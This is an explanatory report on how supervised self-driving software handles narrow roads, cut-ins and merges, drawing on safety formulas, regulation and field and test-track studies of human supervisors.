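### Planning for the other driver's response

Interaction-aware planning predicts what the other vehicle will do based on what the car itself might do. The software estimates how the oncoming driver would respond if the car pulled in or kept going, then compares the outcomes. The left-turn planner that made small probing movements works this way. Game-theoretic planning also assumes that the other driver has their own aims and chooses the response to the car's move that best serves them.

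*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, describes a planner that predicts how a human driver will react to the car's movements. It modelled the driver as choosing the response that best satisfied a set of preferences estimated from recorded driving. At one simulated junction, the car edged backwards so that the human driver would go first. This move came from the planner's prediction of the driver's reaction, not from a programmed courtesy, and it would be just as useful in front of a row of parked cars.

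These planners assume that the other driver has seen the car, understands its movement, wants roughly what the model says they want, and is able to act on it. Some invented figures show what happens when the assumption is wrong. The car can wait at the entrance to a narrow stretch, which costs 10 seconds. Or it can enter at once. If the oncoming driver gives way, it loses no time. If not, the cars end up nose to nose and sorting it out takes a minute. With p as the chance that the other driver gives way, the average cost of entering is:

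60 s × (1 − p)

Entering is better than waiting when p, the chance that the oncoming driver gives way, is above about 83%. A planner that puts the chance at 95% calculates an average loss of only 3 seconds, so the car enters. If local drivers give way only 70% of the time, the average loss is 18 seconds and the car should have waited. The planner's measurements of the road and its arithmetic are correct, but its estimate of p may be based on drivers in a more patient city. At higher speeds, or on a bend, the same mistake could cause a collision rather than a minute's delay.

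Some vehicles can't give way. In Queensland, a bus had to swing into the opposite lane to complete a sharp left turn, so a car in that lane needed to stop short and leave it room. According to the archive's entry, FSD detected this and began to slow, but then hesitated and didn't stop fully. The driver intervened before the situation became unsafe.

Engineers can limit the problem by having the car enter only as far as it can still stop and back out. This works on a short stretch with a good view, but on a long one the car waits at the entrance more often and becomes overcautious again.

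### How drivers show that they will wait

Drivers approaching a bottleneck learn a good deal from how the other car moves, because a nod behind a windscreen is hard to see from 50 m. In *Implicit intention communication as a design opportunity for automated vehicles*, Miller, Leitner and colleagues (2022) found that drivers used both an oncoming car's speed and its position across the road to judge whether it would give way at a narrow passage. Slowing down and moving towards the kerb suggests that a driver will wait, while holding speed near the middle of the road suggests that they won't.

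In *Communication via motion*, Rettenmaier, Dinkel and Bengler (2021) used a driving simulator to test how people respond when an oncoming automated car signals through its movement. The car moved towards the edge of the road to offer the right of way, or towards the middle to claim it. These movements made it easier for the people driving towards it to tell who should go first. People may be bolder in a simulator than on a real street because they have no fear of damaging a real car. The simulated oncoming car also moves in a clean, consistent way.

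The signal has to come early. Two cars each travelling at 30 km/h close an 80 m gap in less than 5 seconds, so if one pulls aside only in the last second or two, the other has little time to respond. The signal also has to be consistent. A car that slows for safety but stays in the middle of the road seems to be yielding but still blocks the way. The oncoming driver may then slow as well, and both cars stop.

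A mixed signal is a good reason for the supervising driver to step in before anything looks dangerous. If the car is slowing without moving over, the driver can steer it into the space at the kerb to show the oncoming driver that they can go first. If the oncoming driver has already pulled in and is waiting, pressing the accelerator may be enough, provided there is plenty of room.

### Driverless taxis nose to nose

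In April 2026, the Hungarian car site Vezess described a video in which two driverless taxis meet on a narrow stretch of street with a pedestrian crossing. Both stop, inch forward and stop again, and they seem to wait for each other's reaction. A third taxi then arrives and makes things worse, and a motorist is caught between them. All three taxis are Jaguar I-Paces, but the site doesn't name the city or the operator. It adds that human drivers often settle such meetings with a wave or a glance, which driverless cars can't yet do.

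The video fits the freezing problem well, since each car may be waiting for the other to respond. It doesn't prove that this was the cause, because a rule about stopping near the crossing, or a fault in one car, could look much the same from the pavement. The lack of hand gestures isn't a full explanation either. Neither car had anyone in the driving seat, but two cars from one fleet could in principle coordinate by radio which one should reverse.

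A few months earlier, three Waymos had blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*, two bumped slightly while making multi-point turns, and a third coming the other way stopped in the road. Residents couldn't get out of their driveways. A worker opened the door of the sideways car, which then backed up by itself, and the first car drove off uphill. Waymo called the incident a learning opportunity. This blockage began with a very low-speed bump, so misjudged clearance probably mattered as much as negotiation.

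Some deadlocks clear without help. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* covers a 21-second video of two Waymos stopped at a junction, with traffic building up behind one of them, until one Waymo turns right. Like the Queensland archive, such videos show what can go wrong but not how often it happens.

### The small bridge in Queensland

The Queensland archive comes from a project led by Zuduo Zheng, a professor of civil engineering, whose team recorded more than 500 safety-critical events in just over 100 days. One of the most persistent faults occurred at a small bridge in his neighbourhood that he had barely noticed before. In *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, Zheng (2026) writes that the car seemed confused almost every time it approached the bridge and began weaving from side to side.

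Two entries in the archive describe one outing. On the way there, FSD was supposed to turn left onto the bridge but got stuck at the intersection. By the time the driver took over, it was too late to turn, and he had to go straight. On the way back, the car was supposed to turn right and almost drove into oncoming traffic. Another entry, possibly about the same place, describes a narrow bridge with a pedestrian refuge in the middle. FSD turned onto it and drifted towards oncoming traffic until the driver intervened. It drifted similarly on a small local road with a 20 km/h limit.

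Yet the same car handled other narrow roads well. It drove along a busy, cramped local street "like an experienced driver". On a steep, crowded road with no lane markings, it dealt smoothly and safely with an oncoming vehicle. On another narrow and chaotic road, it went around a stopped car without trouble. When it met a pick-up truck in a car park, the driver admitted that he would have handled the encounter more awkwardly himself.

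Lack of width can't be the whole explanation, because the unmarked hill should have been harder than a bridge that most drivers cross without thinking. Zheng blames markings and layouts that people read easily but the software doesn't. A refuge in the middle of a narrow bridge could plausibly be one of these, because it splits the road where the software may predict a single lane or a plain centre line. But Zheng also lists poorly marked streets, and steep ones crowded with parked cars, among the places that FSD misread, and the archive's smooth passage was on such a street.

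Self-driving software is brittle on narrow roads, so a good run on one street is weak evidence about the next, even if the two look alike to the driver. Repeated failures at one spot are much better evidence about that spot, so a driver who has seen the car weave at a bridge twice should take the wheel before approaching it a third time. Waiting to see whether the car weaves again is risky when the likely error is a drift into the opposite lane, because the oncoming driver has nowhere to go.

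### Old city centres

Few American test cities have streets like London's. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) describes the city's medieval layout as a maze full of cars, buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians. Uber and the British start-up Wayve began testing there in September with people still at the wheel (CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026), although early invitations to their launch party had promised the city's first autonomous rides. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay on infighting at the transport authority, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall, so narrow streets were at most part of the problem. Companies consider such streets worth attempting, but the London trials do not yet show how often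 the person at the wheel has to step in.

In April 2026, journalists took a Model Y with FSD through the old town of Muiden and into the middle of Amsterdam for AutoWeek's *Chaos, fietsers en trams* (2026). The car crossed a narrow bridge in Muiden without fault and coped well with the crowds in Amsterdam. Near the end of the route, it drove over a junction into a street that was as wide as the one it had left but open only to cyclists. The journalists learned this from enforcement officers driving towards them and expected a fine.

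The car had fitted easily, but the width of the road did not show whether it was allowed there. Old town centres have many such access restrictions, which may be marked by a small sign at the corner or apply only at certain times of day. A driver watching for tight gaps can miss them as easily as the software does.

### The Belgian test

Cycle streets combine both problems. Politie's *De regels van een fietszone* (2025), a summary from the Belgian police, sets out the law for cycle zones. Cyclists may use the full width of the road where traffic runs only in their direction, and the right-hand half on two-way roads. Cars may enter but may not overtake cyclists, and nobody may exceed 30 km/h. A planner that only looks for a wide enough gap will sometimes find one beside a cyclist and try to pass. The car should instead follow the bicycle, even for several hundred metres at 15 km/h, which would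 be overcautious on most other roads.

johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD on such streets and in other low-speed areas. The drives covered about 400 km, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. They ran from the afternoon of 20 July to the morning of 22 July, as The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* gives the dates. The testers used the car's standard driving mode and switched off the setting that lets it exceed the limit by a chosen amount, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*.

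The car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in the cycle streets. According to a European Cyclists' Federation summary relayed in Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, it tried to overtake the same cyclist four times in one drive. The supervising driver aborted all four attempts, so it isn't known how much room the car would have left or whether it would have given up by itself. Four attempts in one drive make a momentary misreading unlikely. According to the test report, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, the car did not display the correct 30 km/h limit in any of the six cycle streets.

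The group's speed findings cover more roads:

| Type of road | How often FSD exceeded the limit | Average speed when it did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h stretches, all conditions | 55% | 44 km/h |
| 30 km/h stretches, nothing holding the car up | 59% | about 46 km/h |
| Residential zones with a 20 km/h limit | 5 of 12 (42%) | 26 km/h |

In the residential zones, children may play across the full width of the street. Because there were only 12 cases there, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. The figures for the 30 km/h stretches are more worrying because a few km/h make such a difference to the danger for anyone who steps out. A car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 14 m if the driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the car starts at 44 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, it is still travelling at about 40 km/h after 14 m. johanna.be's *Full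 Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

The screen showed the wrong limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches in Brussels. Often the car had read the sign correctly, then switched to 50 km/h a few seconds later without passing a new one. Autoblog.nl reports that the ordinary sign-reading system in a Citroën C3 recognised every sign on the same routes and kept showing 30, so the signs seem to have been clear enough. The fault probably arose after the software had read the sign, in whatever step decides which limit applies.

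The test was limited, since an advocacy group ran it over less than two full days and covered only a handful of cycle streets. But the group published video clips and reported what went well. It found the car generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way before it had to. The overtaking attempts therefore look less like generally aggressive driving and more like a local rule missing from the software. Regulators could have foreseen the difficulty. EVwire's *tesla fsd belgium 5000 km road tests completed* reports that a 5,000 km Belgian test before FSD's approval was designed to cover bicycle streets, among other local features.

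Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. According to a study Tesla released earlier in September, also reported by Claims Journal, cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the traffic around them. Matching traffic doesn't explain the Belgian findings, since the car exceeded the limit slightly more often when there was no traffic ahead to set its pace. Tesla's fleet-wide safety figures don't explain them either, because they are sorted by type of road but, as Tesla acknowledges, do not control for how complex the situation was.

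johanna.be sent its report to the Dutch and Flemish authorities on 7 September and asked them to review their approvals. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which had granted the first European approval in April, said that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD a learning system and said that the driver "remains 100% responsible". A driver in Brussels therefore has to read every speed sign personally, and to keep trusting it when the screen shows 50 a few seconds later.

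## Responding to cut-ins, merges and aggressive drivers

The software has less time to respond to a cut-in than to an oncoming vehicle on a narrow street. The vehicle cutting in is already alongside or just ahead, often only a metre away, and a quick lane change can put it in front of the car in about a second. The software has to detect the sideways movement, predict whether the vehicle will enter the lane, slow down by the right amount and then rebuild the gap.

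### From the first sideways movement to the brakes

Drivers drift within their lanes all the time, which makes the start of a cut-in hard to recognize. Suppose the wheels of a car in the next lane are 0.8 m from the line and the car starts moving sideways at 1 m/s. After 0.2 s it has moved 20 cm, which still looks like drifting. Software that brakes at that point will also brake for many cars that stay in their lane, but waiting for a wheel to reach the line delays braking until 0.8 s after the sideways movement began.

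Attentive drivers often start braking before a vehicle cutting in crosses the lane line. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a slower vehicle changed lanes abruptly and the driver behind had to brake. In 63% of the cases, the driver began braking while the other vehicle was still entirely in its original lane. Drivers may also have picked up on other clues, such as an indicator or a slow lorry that the other driver would want to get around.

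The later the car recognizes a slower vehicle ahead, the harder it must brake. The van in the trip across town was 12 m ahead and 4 m/s slower than the car. If the car starts slowing at once, it needs to decelerate at only about 0.7 m/s² to match the van's speed before touching it, which is little more than lifting off the accelerator. That rises to 1 m/s² after a delay of 1 s, 2 m/s² after 2 s, and 4 m/s² after 2.5 s. A supervising driver who feels no slowing in the first second should already have a foot on the brake.

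The software must also switch from following the old lead vehicle to following the new one. If it keeps tracking the old one, it may hold its speed or accelerate while the van moves in. Sensors can lose a vehicle at this moment or put it in the wrong place. Olleja and colleagues placed the vehicles by hand in the video because the study's radar had gaps and sometimes mixed vehicles up. That radar was research equipment from more than a decade ago, so its errors are weak evidence of how often a new car makes them. But a radar with a narrow field of view can still miss a vehicle that is very close and off to one side.

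Hard braking also risks a rear-end collision. Suppose the car wrongly predicts a cut-in and brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h, with another driver 1 second behind. The car stops in about 16 m, so the driver behind has about 30 m to stop, including the gap between the cars. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², that driver needs about 35 m and hits the car. If the car had slowed at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind would have been only about 2 m closer by the time they reacted.

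In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) found that rear-end collisions were the most common type in the state's early crash reports. This suggests that self-driving cars surprise the drivers behind them but doesn't prove it, because rear-end collisions are also common between human drivers in slow city traffic, where companies did much of their testing.

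### How much room is enough

Time to collision doesn't show whether the car could stop if the vehicle ahead braked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that covers this. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is:

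d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_own) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_lead)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_own is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_lead is the hardest braking that the front car might do.

The formula assumes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third term adds the rear car's braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

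Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the response time is 0.5 s and the possible acceleration is 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at up to 8 m/s²:

d = 6.95 + 0.25 + 27.75 − 12.08 ≈ 23 m

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 23 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 14 m |
| The response time is 1 s | 34 m |
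| The front car could stop instantly | 35 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing these values as a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness. If the software assumes that the car ahead may brake extremely hard, that car will rarely brake harder than expected, but the software will drive so defensively that traffic can't flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

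If a car cuts in 10 m ahead at exactly 50 km/h, the same speed as the car behind, TTC is not finite, and software that relied on TTC alone would do nothing. Under the RSS formula, the gap is 13 m too short. If the front car then braked at 8 m/s² and the rear car behaved as the formula assumes, they would collide at a speed difference of about 36 km/h. But a rear car that kept its speed for half a second and then braked as hard as the front car would stop 3 m behind it. A breach of the rule therefore means that avoiding a crash may take hard braking, not that a crash will happen.

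RSS also assigns responsibility. When two cars are side by side, the gap along the road is already unsafe, so the danger begins when the sideways gap becomes unsafe too. The car moving sideways must then stop doing so. If it doesn't, the other car must brake or steer away if it can do so without causing another crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, gives a reckless cut-in as an example of a crash the self-driving car would not be responsible for. It notes that the prescribed responses may be quite harsh because the rules put safety ahead of comfort.

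### Getting the gap back

After the cut-in at 10 m, the car can rebuild its distance by driving 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead. Gaining 13 m takes:

13 m ÷ 2 m/s = 6.5 s

The car satisfies the RSS formula after about 2.5 s, before the full 6.5 s have passed, because at a lower speed it needs a gap of only about 15 m. But it would break the rule again if it returned to 50 km/h at that point. The gap grows throughout the 6.5 s, and in heavy traffic another driver may well move into it, in which case the car has to start again.

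Each cut-in sets the car back by about 13 m, which it covers in just under a second at 50 km/h, so ten in one trip would add less than 10 seconds, even though it can feel to the person on board as though the whole road is pushing past. The effect on the traffic behind may be larger. If each following driver brakes a little harder than the one in front, a mild slowdown grows into a stop farther back, an effect engineers call string instability.

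### What Regulation 157 asks of the car

The version of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) that took effect in January 2023 allows Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h. At 50 km/h it requires a following gap of 1.5 s, or 20.8 m, close to the 23 m in the RSS example. After a cut-in, the car must restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, except in an emergency. It must also try not to amplify the slowdown for the traffic behind.

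For the cut-in itself, the regulation sets out when the car must avoid a collision. The entering vehicle must be slower than the car and hold its speed. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before its front wheel is 0.3 m past the line. And at that point, the TTC must satisfy:

TTC > v_rel ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the difference in speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) implements the rule as a simulated driver that brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 s. The two numbers in the formula come from this simulated driver.

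Under the regulation, a collision is preventable if a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided it. The regulation offers two simulated drivers as guidance. One, called here the threshold driver, notices a cut-in when the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and it brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 s. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to about 7.6 m/s².

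These figures show how close a vehicle has to be for the threshold driver to hit it. If the vehicle is 20 km/h slower, the driver gets 6.4 m closer before braking begins and another 3.6 m closer while braking. The driver therefore can't avoid it if it leaves the middle of its lane less than 10 m ahead. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds, beside the regulation's limit.

| Speed difference | TTC above which the car must avoid a collision | Gap at that TTC, with the wheel 0.3 m past the line | Gap the threshold driver needs when it first notices |
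|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m | 4.4 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m | 10 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14 m | 24 m |

The last two columns give the gap at different moments. In a typical lane, a vehicle moving sideways at 1 m/s takes about 0.7 s to get from one to the other, and at a speed difference of 20 km/h the gap shrinks by 4 m in that time. The simulated threshold driver's 10 m is therefore 6 m by the later moment, when the regulation's limit is 4.5 m. At gaps between 4.5 m and 6 m, the car must avoid a crash that the simulated driver could not. The regulation acknowledges that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a person can't.

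Some cut-ins fall outside the requirement. The formula doesn't apply if the entering vehicle brakes while entering, or if it moves across so fast that its movement is visible for less than 0.72 s. The automated car must normally avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes fully, but this doesn't apply if that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance, as with the car that enters 10 m ahead and then brakes hard. Even then, the system may not simply switch off, and it must still try to reduce the harm.

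On the test track, examiners stage cut-ins with different times to collision (TTC), speed differences and sideways speeds, including some in which a collision can't be avoided. They use cars and, where suitable targets exist, motorcycles. They also test for needless braking. The car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

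None of this applies to a Level 2 system such as FSD. A separate United Nations regulation covers driver assistance.

### The simulated drivers against real ones

The regulation's other simulated driver, the fuzzy driver, is named after fuzzy logic, which grades danger on a scale instead of using a single threshold. It compares the gap with safe and unsafe distances similar to those in RSS and brakes harder as the danger increases, at up to 4 m/s² in gentle braking and up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. Researchers still use it to judge self-driving software, as in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

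The regulation's formulas can make the fuzzy driver model very cautious. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and a vehicle 20 m ahead in the next lane is doing 45 km/h, with 1.5 m between them sideways. The vehicle is drifting towards the car's lane at 10 cm/s, so it would take 15 s to close the sideways gap, and the time to collision (TTC) is over 14 s. The model still treats this as a risk and brakes at about 2.9 m/s².

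Yet neither simulated driver reacts to the car that enters 10 m ahead at equal speed. The threshold driver reacts only when the time to collision is below 2 s, and two cars at equal speed have no time to collision. The fuzzy driver checks for danger only when its own car is faster. The duty to restore the following gap covers this case.

Olleja and colleagues tested both simulated drivers on their 38 near-crashes, replacing the real driver's braking in each recording with the simulated driver's response. If nobody braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

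| | Real drivers | Threshold driver | Fuzzy driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the real driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Began braking while the other vehicle was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The threshold driver didn't brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash, so its timings cover the other 34. Its three crashes all involved vehicles that moved sideways quickly. Its reaction time is the same however fast the other vehicle moves sideways, whereas people seem to react faster when they have to. The fuzzy driver braked more than 2 s before the real driver in five events, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

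The real drivers were probably not unusually good. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that the sample leans towards average or worse, although they excluded events involving distraction. They also excluded drivers who steered away instead of braking. If ordinary people avoided all 38 crashes, a benchmark driver that has three of them is too lenient, and software could match it and still handle fast cut-ins worse than a person. The fuzzy driver has the opposite problem of being too strict, because it may count a crash as preventable only because it had already braked for a harmless drift a second or two earlier.

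*Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025), by contrast, calls the careful human driver model overly conservative, saying it brakes early even when speeds are similar. But the model can't brake until the time-to-collision falls below 2 s, which is hard to reconcile with that criticism. The comparison also uses simulated scenarios and favours the method the paper proposes, so the reconstructed near-crashes are better evidence.

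### Merging by turns

Under Australia's zipper merge rule, when two lanes become one with no line between them, the driver behind gives way to the one in front. The rule is clear when one car is a length ahead, but when the two are almost level, each driver can reasonably think the other should slow down.

Zheng describes having to intervene quickly at a merge in Queensland because neither FSD nor the other vehicle slowed. He sees the merging rule as simple in principle but dependent on informal negotiation. He doesn't say which car was ahead and therefore had priority. Even if it was FSD, it would still have had to respond when the other driver didn't give way.

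The longer a car waits before yielding at a merge, the harder it must brake. Suppose two cars are doing 50 km/h, 60 m from the merge, and one is 1 m ahead. They will get there in 4.3 s. To merge 5 m behind the leading car, which is 4.7 m long, the other car has to drop back 8.7 m. If it starts at once, braking at 0.9 m/s² is enough. If it waits 2 s to see what the leader does, it must brake at 3.2 m/s². After 3 s it must brake at 10 m/s², which is about the limit of good tyres on a dry road.

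If both cars slow equally, they stay level and have the same problem at a lower speed. This is like the freezing problem on narrow roads, except that the cars are still moving. Here too, a small early change in speed works better than a large late one. If a supervising driver sees a car level with their own and feels no change in speed, they should adjust their speed early, usually by easing off.

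Joining a motorway is harder because the lane ends and the traffic beside it is fast. RSS includes the rule that "right-of-way is given, not taken", but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also warn against waiting for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust. A car keeping the 23 m safe distance both in front and behind would need a gap of about 50 m, which dense traffic seldom leaves. Their rules let a car merge in front of one that has priority, as long as the car with priority can stop in time.

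If no gap appears, stopping at the end of the ramp is dangerous because the car must then join fast traffic from a standstill. Mihaylova, Reitmann and colleagues (2025) built this case into a driving simulator in *Injecting Conflict Situations in Autonomous Driving Simulation using CARLA*. They advise using the hard shoulder until there is room, which means crossing a solid line, so the software would have to ask the driver to take over or approve the move. They took the case from an earlier classification that gives it the highest rating for both urgency and the difficulty of the driver's response. Because a handover at that point is so urgent and difficult, the driver would do better to take over at the top of the ramp if the nearest lane is full.

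### Whether people take advantage of cautious cars

If a self-driving car always gives way, other people may learn to push in front of it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to make this argument about pedestrians. Someone who is certain a car will stop has little reason to wait for it. A driver who cuts in has more to lose, since a mistake could damage their car and get them blamed.

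In a controlled field test, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) found that people accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated than in front of one with an ordinary driver (*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*). Drivers also pulled in closer after overtaking it. Favourable information about how automated cars behave led them to drive closer still. This supports the claim that people take advantage of such cars, but drivers in a test know that someone is watching and that the other car is unlikely to hit them.

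Pedestrians who met an apparently driverless car without warning behaved less boldly. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and observed 67 people at a crossing and a traffic circle. Most interacted with the car smoothly, much as they would with any other, and had trouble mainly when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. Few of them could have had practice with driverless cars, so the study can't show how people behave after meeting the same cautious taxis every day for a year.

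Counting cut-ins on real roads also won't show whether drivers deliberately exploit self-driving cars. Drivers move into large gaps, so a self-driving car that keeps 23 m where its neighbours keep 12 m will attract more cut-ins even if nobody notices that it is automated. A fair test would compare cars marked as self-driving with unmarked cars that keep the same distance. This matters because removing the markings would discourage deliberate exploitation but wouldn't stop drivers who simply use the space.

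### More assertive taxis

The Wall Street Journal reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that Waymo had been trying to make its taxis "confidently assertive". A product manager said the change was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco's busy traffic. A taxi that takes its turn at a merge holds up fewer people and is easier to predict than one that keeps hesitating. But the company is describing its own product, and judging whether the change was safe would require rates of collisions and hard braking per mile from before and after it.

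Software trained to drive more assertively may also break traffic rules more often. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. In December, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Assertiveness may not have caused both problems, since even a cautious car could pass a stopped school bus if it misread the scene.

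In a supervised car, more assertive software also leaves the driver less time to intervene. If its following distance were based on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the car could follow at 14 m instead of 23 m at 50 km/h, leaving less room for others to cut in. The driver would then have about 0.7 s less to notice that the software had failed to brake.

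## Supervising the software: staying alert and deciding when to step in

Throughout a trip, a driver supervising a Level 2 car watches the road, predicts what the car is about to do, compares that with what it should do, and steps in if the difference matters. At a left turn across traffic, for example, the driver sees an oncoming car 60 m away, which at 50 km/h will arrive in just over 4 seconds. The turn needs a gap of about 6 seconds, so the driver expects the software to wait, and brakes if the car starts to move.

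This loop can fail at any step. A driver reading a message doesn't see the oncoming car. Another driver sees it but doesn't predict what the software will do. A third notices their own car setting off too early but spends a second wondering whether it has detected something they missed.

Steering by hand keeps drivers attentive, because anyone who stops paying attention soon drifts out of the lane. Level 2 software does the steering, so a lapse of attention has no consequences unless the software makes a mistake at the same moment.

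### Why reliable software is harder to supervise

A driver stays ready to brake when the software makes a mistake at one in ten intersections. In Tesla's tests on fixed European routes, FSD failed at about one in 125. At that rate, a driver who passes ten intersections a day would encounter a failure roughly every 12 days. If engineers made the software ten times better, the driver would go about four months between failures, and each smooth turn would give them more reason to expect the next to go smoothly too.

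This can cancel out the improvement, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the present software makes 8 errors over 1,000 intersections and the driver misses 5% of them, so 0.4 errors get through on average. The improved software makes only 0.8 errors, but if its more relaxed driver misses a third of them, about 0.27 get through, which is a reduction of a third rather than 90%. If the driver misses half, the benefit disappears. Real drivers may do better or worse, and most errors at intersections don't end in a crash. But the safety of a supervised car depends on both the software's error rate and the share of errors the driver misses, and reducing the first can increase the second.

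### A test with 76 drivers

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) tested what drivers do when a system that has worked perfectly meets something it can't handle. Each of 76 people supervised a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden, while a safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation. For 30 minutes the car followed another one at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary object, which was an inflatable car for 30 participants and a garbage bag for the other 46. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

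Sixteen participants had received written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training, which told them to supervise throughout and that the system might not handle things like potholes and objects in the lane. They also received reminders if they looked away for too long or too often.

Even so, 21 of the 76 hit the object.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
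| Hands not required on the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| High trust that the car would handle the object | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Most of the drivers who crashed were looking at the road. Drivers could first see the object from a crest, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before they would reach it. In the last 2 seconds, all but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road. Yet about a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, roughly half never steered, and none braked.

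The high-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, typically more than 7 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers steered earlier, starting a median of 1.91 seconds before the object, compared with 1.10 seconds for the high-trust drivers. In an earlier analysis of the same experiments, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

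Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what drivers expect to see. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows slowly at first and then very quickly. A driver who is steering by hand expects to keep that growth small and brakes when it is greater than expected. A driver who thinks the car will brake expects the image to keep growing for a while before the car responds. By the time the obstacle looks larger than this driver expected, there may be no room left. The same would apply to a supervisor who watches a van cut in and assumes that the car has already detected it.

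Participants rated their trust after the event, so hindsight may have influenced their ratings. Someone who has just driven into a balloon car may say they trusted the system because that explains why they did nothing, while someone who steered away may decide they never trusted it. Trust also can't be the whole explanation, because the 25 high-trust drivers who avoided the object took the wheel and started to steer at about the same time as the low-trust drivers. The study therefore can't show how much of the difference in crashes trust caused.

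### Whether hands on the wheel help

The rule about hands made no clear difference to how often people crashed or how early they steered. The crash rate was 4 percentage points higher with the rule, but the statistical uncertainty ranges from about 17 points lower to 25 points higher. With so few drivers, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The object was also straight ahead, so the driver had to recognize that the car wouldn't avoid it, and holding the wheel doesn't help with that. It may help more when the software suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver can feel the movement and resist it before working out what has happened. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers coped better with a silent drift out of the lane if the system made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road. On the small bridge in Queensland, where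 the car weaved towards oncoming traffic, a driver already holding the wheel would not lose time reaching for it.

The test has other limits. It took place on a track with only one other vehicle, and everyone knew they were in a study. These conditions and the presence of researchers may have made people more or less careful than usual. The thirty-minute exposure was also much shorter than the months an owner takes to get used to a car, so it probably understates how far trust can grow.

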